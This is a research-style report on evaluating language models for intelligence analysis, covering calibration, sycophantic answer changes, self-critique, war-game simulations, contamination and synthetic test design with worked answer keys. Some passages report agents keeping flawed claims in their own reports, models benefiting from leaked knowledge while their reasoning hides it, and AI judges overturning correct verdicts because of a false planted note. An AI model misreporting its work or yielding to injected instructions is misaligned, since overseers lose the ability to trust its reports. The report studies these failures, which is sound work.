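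In autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11 per cent. In the firm's posts on new releases that October and November, Claude Opus 5.5 had 50 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 59 per cent, both at maximum effort.

Most of a model's answers can be right even when this rate is high. The test also gives a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. From these figures, Carbon's answers work out to roughly 59 right and 5 wrong per hundred questions, and Opus's to about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly, but a reader who could not check the answers might still prefer Carbon.

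The test measures whether a model recognises the limits of its own memory, not whether it notices a gap in a case file. A model may remember everything relevant about armies and satellites and still not see that the file omits the coverage. A model that rarely guesses at dates could fill that gap without noticing, and one that often guesses could notice it. Researchers could give the same models both kinds of test to see whether the two habits go together.

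### A system that asks good questions

The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. Microsoft AI (2026) announced results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was right in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent. The physicians worked alone and had no specialists to consult.

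*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. For example, the system has to name a blood test rather than ask for "blood work". The system decides when to stop and give a single diagnosis. The researchers also added up the cost of the visits and tests, which discouraged the system from ordering everything.

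MAI-DxO has a single model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that best separate them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. This is close to what Heuer wanted analysts to do. But most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6 per cent accuracy without the panel, with tests and visits costing $7,850 per case. With the panel, it reached 79.9 per cent at $2,397 per case, or 85.5 per cent at $7,184. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

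So models can be good at finding out what they don't know. The deep research agents may have done badly partly because nothing suggested to them that a query was incomplete, whereas the medical system was set up to ask questions. Medicine also has a well-known set of questions and tests, while intelligence analysts have no textbook list of what to check when they see a suspicious troop movement.

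The simulation also removes the problem of unobtainable evidence. At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a request went beyond the published case. Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which lines of inquiry did not lead to the diagnosis, since the published case contained what its authors had thought relevant, so they had the Gatekeeper invent realistic results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, flagged only eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

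The change makes the test of diagnosis fairer, but it means that every sensible question gets an answer. The system never had to judge a case in which the decisive scan was impossible. It also had no gaps to fill from its own training, whereas Roberts's ACH program supplied its own evidence. An intelligence test in this format would have the same leak. One remedy is to withhold some useful and some useless findings at random, so that "not available" reveals nothing about the answer.

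The Gatekeeper has the diagnosis, but it must also report truthfully what any requested test would have found, regardless of who asks or why. If the system orders the right scan and the scan is clear, that is evidence of absence, subject only to the scan's ordinary error rate. An adversary's answers, however, depend on what the adversary wants the analyst to believe. An army that learns which valley the analysts are asking about can move its hospitals to the other valley, so even a well-chosen question may produce a misleading answer.

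## Can models argue against their own conclusions, or reason as an adversary would?

A model that asks good questions about a case may still be poor at questioning its own answer. Devil's advocacy and the premortem test a judgement after the analyst has reached it. Red-cell analysis requires a separate skill, working out what the other side will do. Models write fluent objections and play hostile leaders convincingly. In experiments, though, they often abandon correct answers when challenged, or explain exactly what is wrong with a conclusion and then keep it. There is little evidence on how well they predict what real adversaries will do.

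### Raising an objection and acting on it

In the CIA's manual, a devil's advocate sets out the main judgement, then picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge. The advocate checks whether any of the evidence is doubtful, incomplete or planted, and presents the best case for a different conclusion. If colleagues in the border case think the troops are on exercise, the advocate might argue that the army has hidden its field hospitals.

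In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the analysts imagine that a month has passed and the army has attacked. Each analyst separately writes down why the team got it wrong, and then they compare lists and reconsider their judgement. One might write that the satellite photographed only one of the two valleys, and another that the government decided to attack only after the report went out. They can still fix the first problem but not the second, because there was no decision to detect when they wrote the report.

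Both procedures end with the model deciding whether to change its judgement. The objection about the valley should change it a lot, while a trivial objection should not. A model can score well by writing fluently if the test marks only its objections, or by giving in if the test marks only whether it changes its mind.

### What happens when someone disagrees

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, counted good and bad changes of answer separately. They asked models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, and supplied an excerpt containing the evidence for each. After the model answered, they told it that another assistant, specialised in the subject, had given the opposite answer without offering a reason.

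Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right at first, then corrects a share *b* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *h* of its right ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Accuracy rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is its chance of correcting a wrong answer, and h is its chance of abandoning a right one. A model that starts with 90 per cent right must therefore be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. If it answers 100 questions, then corrects 5 of its 10 mistakes and abandons 9 of its 90 right answers, it is only five times as likely, and it ends with four fewer right answers.

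Five older models lost between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points over 1,989 questions. Tang and Lin also tried four newer models on about 250 questions:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Ratio needed | Actual ratio | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 8.3 | 1.8 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 9.0 | 2.3 | −4.8 |
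| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 8.8 | 2.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 8.3 | 11.0 | +0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8's gain comes from four corrections against three abandoned right answers, so the main finding is that it rarely changed its answers. The disagreement seems to have led GPT-5.6 Terra to abandon more right answers without correcting more mistakes. When Tang and Lin simply asked it to reconsider, it corrected the same share of its mistakes (it had only 27) but abandoned just 3.6 per cent of its right answers.

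It may have been reasonable for the models to give way. If a model and a specialist are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree on a yes-or-no question. But this specialist contradicted every answer, so the disagreement was no evidence that an answer was wrong, and the models had no way of knowing that. A devil's advocate is also told to disagree, so analysts should weigh the advocate's arguments and ignore the disagreement itself.

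A model that can build a strong case against a conclusion may not be able to resist that case. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to devil's advocacy, in which each model argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, the model answered the same question and, if it was right, read the argument. Qwen3.5-35B then abandoned 17.5 per cent of its right answers, GPT-5.1 about 23 per cent, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 97 per cent. Telling the models that they had written the argument raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. The experiment measured only harm, since every trial began with a right answer, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning.

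Tang and Lin told three older models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. With this instruction, the models abandoned 76 right answers, down from 171, and corrected 45 wrong ones, up from 39. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument, and in that version of the test it made no significant difference to the four newer models.

### When a second look helps

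Models can also make their answers worse by reviewing them, even when nobody contradicts them. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to review their own answers. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang then compared five ways of asking for the review, using the reading questions and eleven of the models. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request did the least harm, and the more strongly a prompt pushed for a different answer, the more correct answers the models made wrong relative to the mistakes they fixed.

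Reviewing an answer helps a model most when it can check whether the answer is right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its work, it changed 17.9 per cent of all its answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75 per cent from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong.

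Most intelligence judgements are more like the second task, since nobody can quickly verify that an army plans to attack. But parts of a judgement are easy to check, such as whether a cited report supports a claim or whether the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and self-review should be more useful for those parts.

The space a model has to reason also affects how well it responds to a challenge. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged models from the Qwen family without new information, much as a user might by asking "Are you sure?" When the models could write only about 70 words before their final answer, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.6 points in the three set-ups tested. With about 750 words, it rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points. A premortem that allows one sentence per reason may therefore do worse than one that lets the model work through each reason.

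A model can notice that its answer is wrong and still fail to correct it. On one multiple-choice task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet accuracy barely changed. When a question has more than two options, a model can replace one wrong answer with another, and an analyst choosing among four hypotheses can do the same.

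A separate model can also act as the critic. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. When they started with different answers, the debate was far more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one. Debating real disagreements has an advantage over telling a model to object, because it concentrates on questions where at least one model must be wrong. The risk is that the better debater wins whether or not it is right. Qwen3's answers tended to look more persuasive to a non-expert even when they were wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 conceded more easily.

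### Sound objections that change nothing

In longer work, models often make the opposite mistake and fail to act on their own sound objections. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight AI agents carry out 100 research tasks each and review their own report at the end of each task. According to a model judge, the agent identified a serious flaw and failed to correct it in 82.5 per cent of the 800 runs. The judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues are less confident in findings of this kind than in those that leave a clear trace in the files, so the figure is rough.

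One agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, concluded that no model could exceed 85 per cent accuracy at detecting slips in data that the agent had simulated itself. It then raised the right alternative explanation, that the simulated data might be harder than real data. It called this "plausible" but dismissed it with three arguments. The first relied on a pattern that the agent had built into the data, the second on a perfect score in a condition that involved no touch, and the third on a comparison between two different types of model. None of them addressed whether the data were too hard. The agent had strong evidence that they were, because an earlier version of its simulation, with larger slips, had produced scores of 100 per cent.

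This would pass a checklist for devil's advocacy because the agent stated an alternative and gave reasons for rejecting it. To catch the failure, a grader has to check whether each reason makes the alternative less likely. The perfect score without touch was about as probable whether or not the slip data were too hard, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Another agent reported that its simple forecasting method had beaten a more complex one by 22.4 per cent. In its own review, it wrote that the finding was "uninterpretable" because the complex model had almost certainly failed to train properly. It still opened its abstract with the result. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could hold back a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. That would help when an agent ignores its own objections, but not when it never considers another explanation.

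A model can also respond to criticism by making its claims vaguer. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) asked models to revise scientific paragraphs over several rounds of review without adding new evidence. In one revision, a model responded to doubts from its own review by replacing the claim that a network "has better stability properties" with a statement that the authors did not claim this. An intelligence report revised in this way would look more careful but contain less information.

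### Imagining failure, and asking for several estimates

There is little direct evidence on premortems by models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested one prompt that combined imagined scenarios with a premortem. Over 464 comparisons, it improved the average accuracy score by 0.004, which could easily be due to chance. None of the other prompts reliably helped either. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The study also measured only the final forecast, so the premortems may have contained good reasons that the models failed to use.

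Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can predict where their own reasoning is likely to vary. They had a model forecast each of 59 basketball games nine times and listed the assumptions on which its forecasts differed. When asked in advance to predict those assumptions, the model did worse than a random shuffle of the same items. Before Iowa State's game against Kentucky, for example, it suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. A point on which forecasts differ need not decide the game, so the model might still be good at identifying how a team could lose. But an analyst can't rely on it to identify the assumptions its own answer depends on.

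A simpler way to make a model consider other possibilities is to ask for several estimates. Psychologists have found that the average of two guesses from the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and compared the weighted average with a single answer. The first stage tested six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for anchoring, hindsight and three other biases.

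Asking for five estimates instead of one did not reduce bias uniformly. Jhang fixed 45 statistical tests in advance, some comparing the two formats and others measuring bias in the single answers. Eleven found a reliable effect in one direction, but only one effect, a harmful one, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. In that test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely the event was. Asking for five estimates raised its error by about 10 points. Part of this increase may be mechanical, because the right answer was 100 per cent and any spread in the estimates pulls the average down. Yet the same format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

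The results for anchoring were just as uneven. On an index where 0 means an irrelevant number has no influence and 1 means estimates move fully in line with it, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b worsened from 0.04 to 0.20.

In a follow-up, Jhang gave four models problems that Bayes' rule could solve. Their average error was 5.1 points with a single estimate, 7.8 with several estimates and 10.5 with several weighted estimates, but only 0.8 when they worked through the arithmetic. Making several estimates helped on another set of problems, which described the same facts as either successes or failures, but doing the arithmetic eliminated the error. Models should therefore calculate the answer when the evidence allows it.

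### Reasoning as a particular adversary

A red-cell analyst often writes in the first person, as the foreign leader, and has to work out what that leader wants, believes, knows and can do. In the border case, a generic enemy attacks as soon as the troops are ready. A particular president might want a trade concession, wrongly believe that the neighbour's ally will stay out of a war, be unaware that a satellite has photographed the troops, and have fuel for only ten days.

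The leader's knowledge is probably the hardest part to simulate, because the analyst must set aside everything the leader could not know. A model given the whole case file has the same problem. If the case is historical, the model may also have learned the outcome in training.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists other demands, such as understanding the non-material costs of war and knowing when to slow a crisis down. It also describes an influential early experiment in which five models each ran simulated countries through a 14-day crisis. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. All the models were prone to escalating suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

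The best-known comparison with people is also dated. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' responses. Comparisons between experts and 2026 models are hard to find.

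Newer models reason as adversaries with more sophistication. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

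This fits the historical record poorly. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, and a model that never considers withdrawal would have advised the Americans badly. But a model might fight to the end when playing a leader in a game and still predict correctly that a real president would back down. The simulation didn't test such predictions. It also had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game's rules.

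### What would count as a correct prediction?

A leader's actual choice is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, even when historians know what the leader chose. Suppose the information available at the time implied a 30 per cent chance that the president would attack, and he did. A model that had forecast 90 per cent would look far better than one that had forecast 30. The squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, would be 0.01 for the first model and 0.49 for the second. But over many crises with the same 30 per cent chance of attack, the first model would average 0.57 and the second 0.21. Researchers can therefore reward good probabilities over a large set of cases, but they can learn little from one.

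If the leader's choice is unknown, researchers could compare the model's probabilities with the choices of experts who play the same leader. A close match would show that the model reasons like those experts, who may share a mistaken view of the leader. Archives and later interviews sometimes provide a better standard, because they reveal what the leader believed. For example, a model asked in 2002 why Iraq was acting as though it had banned weapons would have deserved credit for mentioning Saddam's fear of looking weak to Iran, regardless of what it predicted he would do next.

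Changing one fact at a time can also help test whether a model is reasoning from the president's point of view. If the case file adds a secret that only the analyst knows, such as the satellite's position, the model's prediction of the president's choice should stay the same. If the president learns that the neighbour's ally will fight, the predicted chance of an attack should normally fall. A model that reacts to both changes, or to neither, is not reasoning from the president's point of view. This test needs no record of what any president did, although it would miss a model whose initial prediction is badly wrong but changes in the right direction.

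### Do models push analysts towards the mainstream view?

Red cells and devil's advocates are meant to supply views that the rest of the office lacks. In June 2026, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University argued that generative AI may do the opposite, because it helps frame the problem before the analyst has reached any view and tends to favour the most common interpretation. An analyst short of time may then accept its fluent text uncritically. The researcher's proposed remedies include using several models alongside human judgement and continuing to require dissent.

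The argument is plausible, and it fits the finding that models repeat themselves when listing explanations. But it was made without measuring analysts' work, and the evidence on how much models' output varies is mixed. Reber and colleagues found a median of 28 distinct points of disagreement among nine forecasts of the same basketball game, though some of this variety came from basing the forecasts on different scouting reports. On questions about world events, the number seemed to level off at about five. An analyst who asks for only one forecast sees none of this variety. However, forecasts can rest on different assumptions and still reach the same conclusion.

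A second model might well miss what the first one missed, since the eight agents that Fei and colleagues studied had largely the same common failures. However, Nikeghbal and colleagues pooled arguments from several models and picked the most effective one for each question. The share of answers that changed was up to 23.6 points higher with these arguments than with the models' own. Picking the best argument from a large pool would probably produce some of that gain even if one model had written the whole pool.

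None of these studies measured how using a model affects analysts. A direct test would give the same case file to groups working with and without a model, and compare the range of explanations they consider. The test needs groups without a model because people also converge on one explanation without AI, as most American intelligence agencies did over Iraq in 2002.

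## How could a sound test be built and scored?

A sound test needs cases where the examiner knows the right answer but the model's training data doesn't include it. Such cases are hard to find because language models are trained on much of what people have written about the past, including accounts of well-known intelligence failures.

### Which cases has the model not seen?

Famous historical cases are realistic, and later inquiries often established what was true. But the model may have been trained on text that contains the test's material or answers, a problem called contamination. The text need not be an exact copy; *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions among the sources. A model given the 2002 intelligence on Iraq may therefore repeat from its training both the finding that there were no stockpiles of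 weapons of mass destruction and later writers' views on which assumptions were to blame.

Telling the model to forget the outcome does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023, then had them forecast 477 later events, some from before the models' training ended and some from after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both sets equally well, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap in performance. It closed 91 per cent of the gap in business but 33 per cent in politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to intelligence work.

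The later events might simply have been harder to forecast. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek's training period but after GPT-5.1's. Their squared-error scores were 0.136 and 0.204, where lower is better. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead on questions that neither model could have seen, so DeepSeek's advantage on the late-2024 questions probably came from memory.

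An examiner can check what a model remembers before using a historical case. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks whether the model genuinely remembers an event and, if so, for details that it could know only from memory. The details are needed because a model's claim to remember is unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested recall of 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. GPT-5 was right about every political and economic event it claimed to recall, but some other models claimed to recognise events and then got them wrong. A model's denial is also weak evidence, since a half-remembered outcome can still affect its forecast.

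Examiners also need a fair baseline when testing whether a model remembers an event. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2 per cent. On their scale, guessing should score 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it could not have known the answers. General associations with dates and periods can produce such a score. Six of seven modern models still did better than a comparison model that could not know the outcomes. To show that a model remembers a particular coup, an examiner should similarly compare that model with others that could not know about the coup, though the few that exist are small.

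Tests based on obscure history are safer from memorisation than tests based on famous history. For *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark drawn from old books, researchers checked for memorised text and got no correct answers in 240 tries. They still think it is too late to create a historical test set that is truly hidden from models, and recommend letting developers exclude particular books from training. Another option is to ask about something that nobody wrote down. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. Models without special training scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, even though they knew about the individual papers. An intelligence version could have models judge which of two little-known troop build-ups lasted longer.

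Using recent events avoids the problem for a while, but the examiner has to wait for an outcome, and each new model makes more of the old questions unusable. Some intelligence questions never get a public answer.

Rewriting an old case is quicker than writing a new one. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) replaced the names and citations in 406 legal problems with fictitious ones, and the accuracy of four systems fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Given only the original citation, the systems were right 42 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They evidently knew many of the cases but seldom needed that knowledge to answer.

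An intelligence case would be harder to disguise. If "Iraq" becomes "Country A", the aluminium tubes and the defector's claims about mobile laboratories still identify the case. Changing those details too may change what the evidence supports, in which case the historical outcome is no longer a good answer key. Rewritten cases can also get into later training data. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calls this evasive contamination and notes that it can happen by accident, for instance when people discuss a benchmark's questions online.

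Invented cases are the best choice for testing how a model weighs evidence. In tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes a new synthetic test set made to limit contamination. The closest precedent in intelligence comes from IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, IARPA developed problems that contain all the information needed to solve them and have a standard for judging the solution. An examiner can also invent the probabilities.

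### Building a case from known probabilities

The border case can serve as the first file in such a test. The examiner would build it as follows:

1. Write down the probability model. An exercise and an attack start out equally likely, and each piece of evidence has a stated probability under each. The model also specifies which reports are copies and when the army plants false ones.
2. Have a program pick the truth at random, then draw the evidence using those probabilities. It will sometimes produce an attack with no field hospitals in sight.
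3. Turn the draws into reports, and have somebody else extract the facts from the reports to check that the writing did not change them.
4. Calculate the correct probability with Bayes' rule. For two independent reports of cancelled leave and no visible hospitals, the chance of an exercise is 78 per cent.
5. Write altered versions of the file and recalculate.

The 78 per cent comes from how the program generates files, not from an expert's opinion. If the program produced thousands of files, about 78 per cent of those with these three pieces of evidence would describe an exercise.

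The altered versions test whether the model responds to the right things. One adds an intercepted message ordering the troops home on Saturday. Suppose the army has two radio channels. It knows foreigners listen to the open channel, and it sends such messages there before 60 per cent of exercises and 60 per cent of attacks. It believes the other channel is secure, and it sends them there before 60 per cent of exercises but only 3 per cent of attacks.

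| Change to the file | Correct probability of an exercise | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | – |
| Put the reports in a different order | 78% | Moving towards whichever hypothesis the first report favours |
| Repeat one leave report, naming the same informant | 78% | Counting the copy as new evidence, which gives 61% |
| Remove the photographs, because cloud covered the border | 16% | Assuming there are no hospitals and staying near 78% |
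| Add a false message on the open channel, before an attack | 78% | Believing it, which gives 99% if the model treats the channel as secure |
| Add a genuine message on the secure channel, before an exercise | 99% | Dismissing it as a trick and staying at 78% |

The two messages have the same wording, so a model cannot do well on both by trusting or distrusting everything. The cloud must appear at random, so that missing photographs are not a clue in themselves.

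The examiner also has to decide how the model will learn the probabilities. Printing "0.05" next to the hospitals reduces the test to arithmetic. Leaving the number out makes it partly a test of what the model knows about armies, and the answer key is then no longer certain. A sensible compromise is to include a record of this army's past deployments, from which the model can work out how often hospitals appeared. The record has to be long because four or five past attacks would leave the rate in doubt.

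Files like this are much tidier than real intelligence. A model could learn from practice that a repeated report is usually a trap, so the examiner should vary the plots, wording and kinds of evidence, and reserve some designs for the final test.

### Measuring the parts and the conclusion

The test should score each part of the analysis separately, because a single score would not show which part went wrong. The first score is hypothesis coverage, the share of the explanations in the probability model that the language model lists before seeing them. Some explanations are more probable than others, so the examiner should also add up the probabilities of the ones the language model listed.

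For example, suppose an exercise, an attack and a show of force start out as equally likely explanations for the army's activity. With the numbers used earlier for a show of force, the evidence raises its probability to 74 per cent. A model that lists only an exercise and an attack has found two-thirds of the explanations, but they account for only about a quarter of the probability. As with lists of assumptions, the examiner should limit how many explanations a model can list, perhaps to five.

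To measure how well the model judges evidence, the examiner asks how probable each item is under each hypothesis, calculates the likelihood ratio, and compares it with the true one:

error = | log₂(model's ratio / true ratio) |

The error is the number of doublings between the model's ratio and the true ratio. For the missing hospitals, the true ratio is 18 to 1 in favour of an exercise. A model that gives 9 to 1 or 36 to 1 in favour of an exercise is off by one doubling, and a model that gives 18 to 1 in favour of an attack is off by more than eight. Some items should have a true ratio of 1 to 1, because models in the gene experiments tended to treat uninformative results as favouring one hypothesis.

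The same ratios show whether the model combines its own judgements correctly. If it assigns the hospital evidence a ratio of 9 to 1 and judges the leave reports correctly, those ratios imply a 64 per cent chance of an exercise. If it answers 64 per cent, it misjudged the hospital evidence but then reasoned consistently. If it answers 90 per cent, something other than its stated ratios affected the answer.

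Stability under reordering is measured by the average difference between the model's answers to files that contain the same reports in different orders. Models also give different answers to identical files, so the average difference between those answers is needed as a baseline. If answers differ by 6 points between identical files and 7 between reordered ones, order hardly matters.

For the final probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, and lower is better. If q is the probability that the evidence supports, the expected score is:

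q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the model's answer, p, and it is smallest when p equals q. If q is 0.78, a model that reports 78 per cent has an expected score of 0.78 × 0.22² + 0.22 × 0.78², or 0.172. A model that reports 95 per cent has an expected score of 0.78 × 0.05² + 0.22 × 0.95², or 0.201. Exaggerating therefore worsens the expected score by about 0.03 per case.

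As with predictions of a leader's choice, a single case shows little, because the model that exaggerates scores better whenever the troops are on exercise. An examiner would need roughly a hundred cases like this one before the honest model's lead was likely to be distinguishable from luck. In a synthetic test, the examiner knows q and can directly score the squared distance between each model's estimate and q. Tests that use real events need many more cases because the examiner doesn't know q.

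### Does the written analysis drive the answer?

A model might read the file, settle on an answer, and then fill in a matrix to match. This is hard to detect in people, but an examiner can test a model for it by changing the matrix and running the case again.

Suppose the model's matrix gives the missing hospitals a probability of 0.9 in an exercise and 0.05 before an attack. The examiner changes 0.05 to 0.9, so that the hospitals' absence no longer favours either hypothesis, and gives the file and the altered matrix to the model in a fresh session. If the conclusion depends on the matrix, the probability of an exercise should fall from 78 to 16 per cent. If the model still answers 78 per cent, it has probably gone back to the file and ignored the matrix. The model may also point out that the new entry contradicts the army's record. A careful analyst would do the same, so the examiner should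 record that response separately.

The examiner can also do the reverse, leaving the matrix alone and altering the army's record in the file so that hospitals are as rare before attacks as during exercises. If the model's conclusion changes with the file but never with the matrix, the model isn't using the matrix to reach it. Changing a cell by a trivial amount shows whether the model reacts to any alteration, however small. Removing the file and leaving only the matrix would be a weaker test, since the model would have nothing else to reason from.

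These tests show how a supplied matrix affects the model in a new session. In the original session, the model might still have chosen its answer before filling in the matrix. Comparing its answers with and without the matrix helps check for this, especially in cases it normally gets wrong.

Recent experiments give good reason to make such checks. Li and colleagues inspected the reasoning that models wrote when told to ignore everything after January 2023. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8 per cent of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, so an examiner who read only the reasoning would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet these models benefited more from leaked knowledge, with a gap of 0.097 in their scores against 0.067 for the other models. Li and colleagues suggest that the training teaches models to justify an answer they already have, but these models could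 also simply remember more.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that a model can state the correct conclusion and then give a verdict that contradicts it. They studied models that grade the work of AI agents and can run code or query a database to check it. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database, but failed the agent because a note in the judge's instructions falsely stated that an expert had found the work incomplete. Another model classified the cases in which such notes overturned a correct verdict. In 75 per cent of these cases for Claude Opus and 67 per cent for Claude Sonnet, the judge had investigated and stated the correct conclusion before contradicting it in the verdict.

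### Marking cases that have no answer key

Real case files often have no known answer and no agreed probabilities. For these, an examiner can mark the quality of the report, and the US intelligence agencies already have a guide for doing so. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and in line with nine standards of tradecraft. It also makes the standards the core criteria for reviewing finished reports. Applied to the border case, the nine standards might lead to these checks:

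| Standard | What a marker could look for |
|---|---|
| Quality of sources | A warning that both leave reports may have come from one informant |
| Uncertainty | A probability, and the reasons it is not higher or lower |
| Facts, assumptions and judgements | "No hospitals seen" kept apart from "this army always sets up hospitals" |
| Alternatives | A show of force, with signs that would make it more likely |
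| Relevance | What the judgement means for an official deciding whether to evacuate a town |
| Argument | A clear main message that deals with the contrary evidence |
| Change | How the judgement differs from last week's |
| Accuracy | A definite judgement that someone can later compare with events |
| Visual information | A map of the area the satellite photographed |

Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a model that answers "impossible to tell" whenever the evidence conflicts would score poorly.

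The directive also fixes what words of probability mean. Each range has two permitted terms:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

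In the synthetic files, the rating for an exercise should go from "likely" to "very unlikely" when the photographs disappear, and from "likely" to "almost certain" when the genuine message arrives. These words aren't precise enough to replace numbers, because 56 and 79 per cent are both "likely". The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may call an exercise likely and have little confidence in that estimate, but may not state both in the same sentence.

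People do not apply the standards very consistently. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had fifteen people mark 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. After two hours of training and practice, the markers used ODNI's detailed rating scale, without the standard on changes from earlier analysis. On a scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor, agreement was 0.366 for a single marker, 0.608 for the average of three markers and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. Without the standard on visual information, agreement for the average of three markers rose to 0.759.

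The markers were humanities postgraduates, so trained reviewers might agree with each other more. But Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder to mark than the self-contained ones they used, and they recommend at least three markers. Their result is a reason to be cautious about any small difference between a model's score and an analyst's on this scale.

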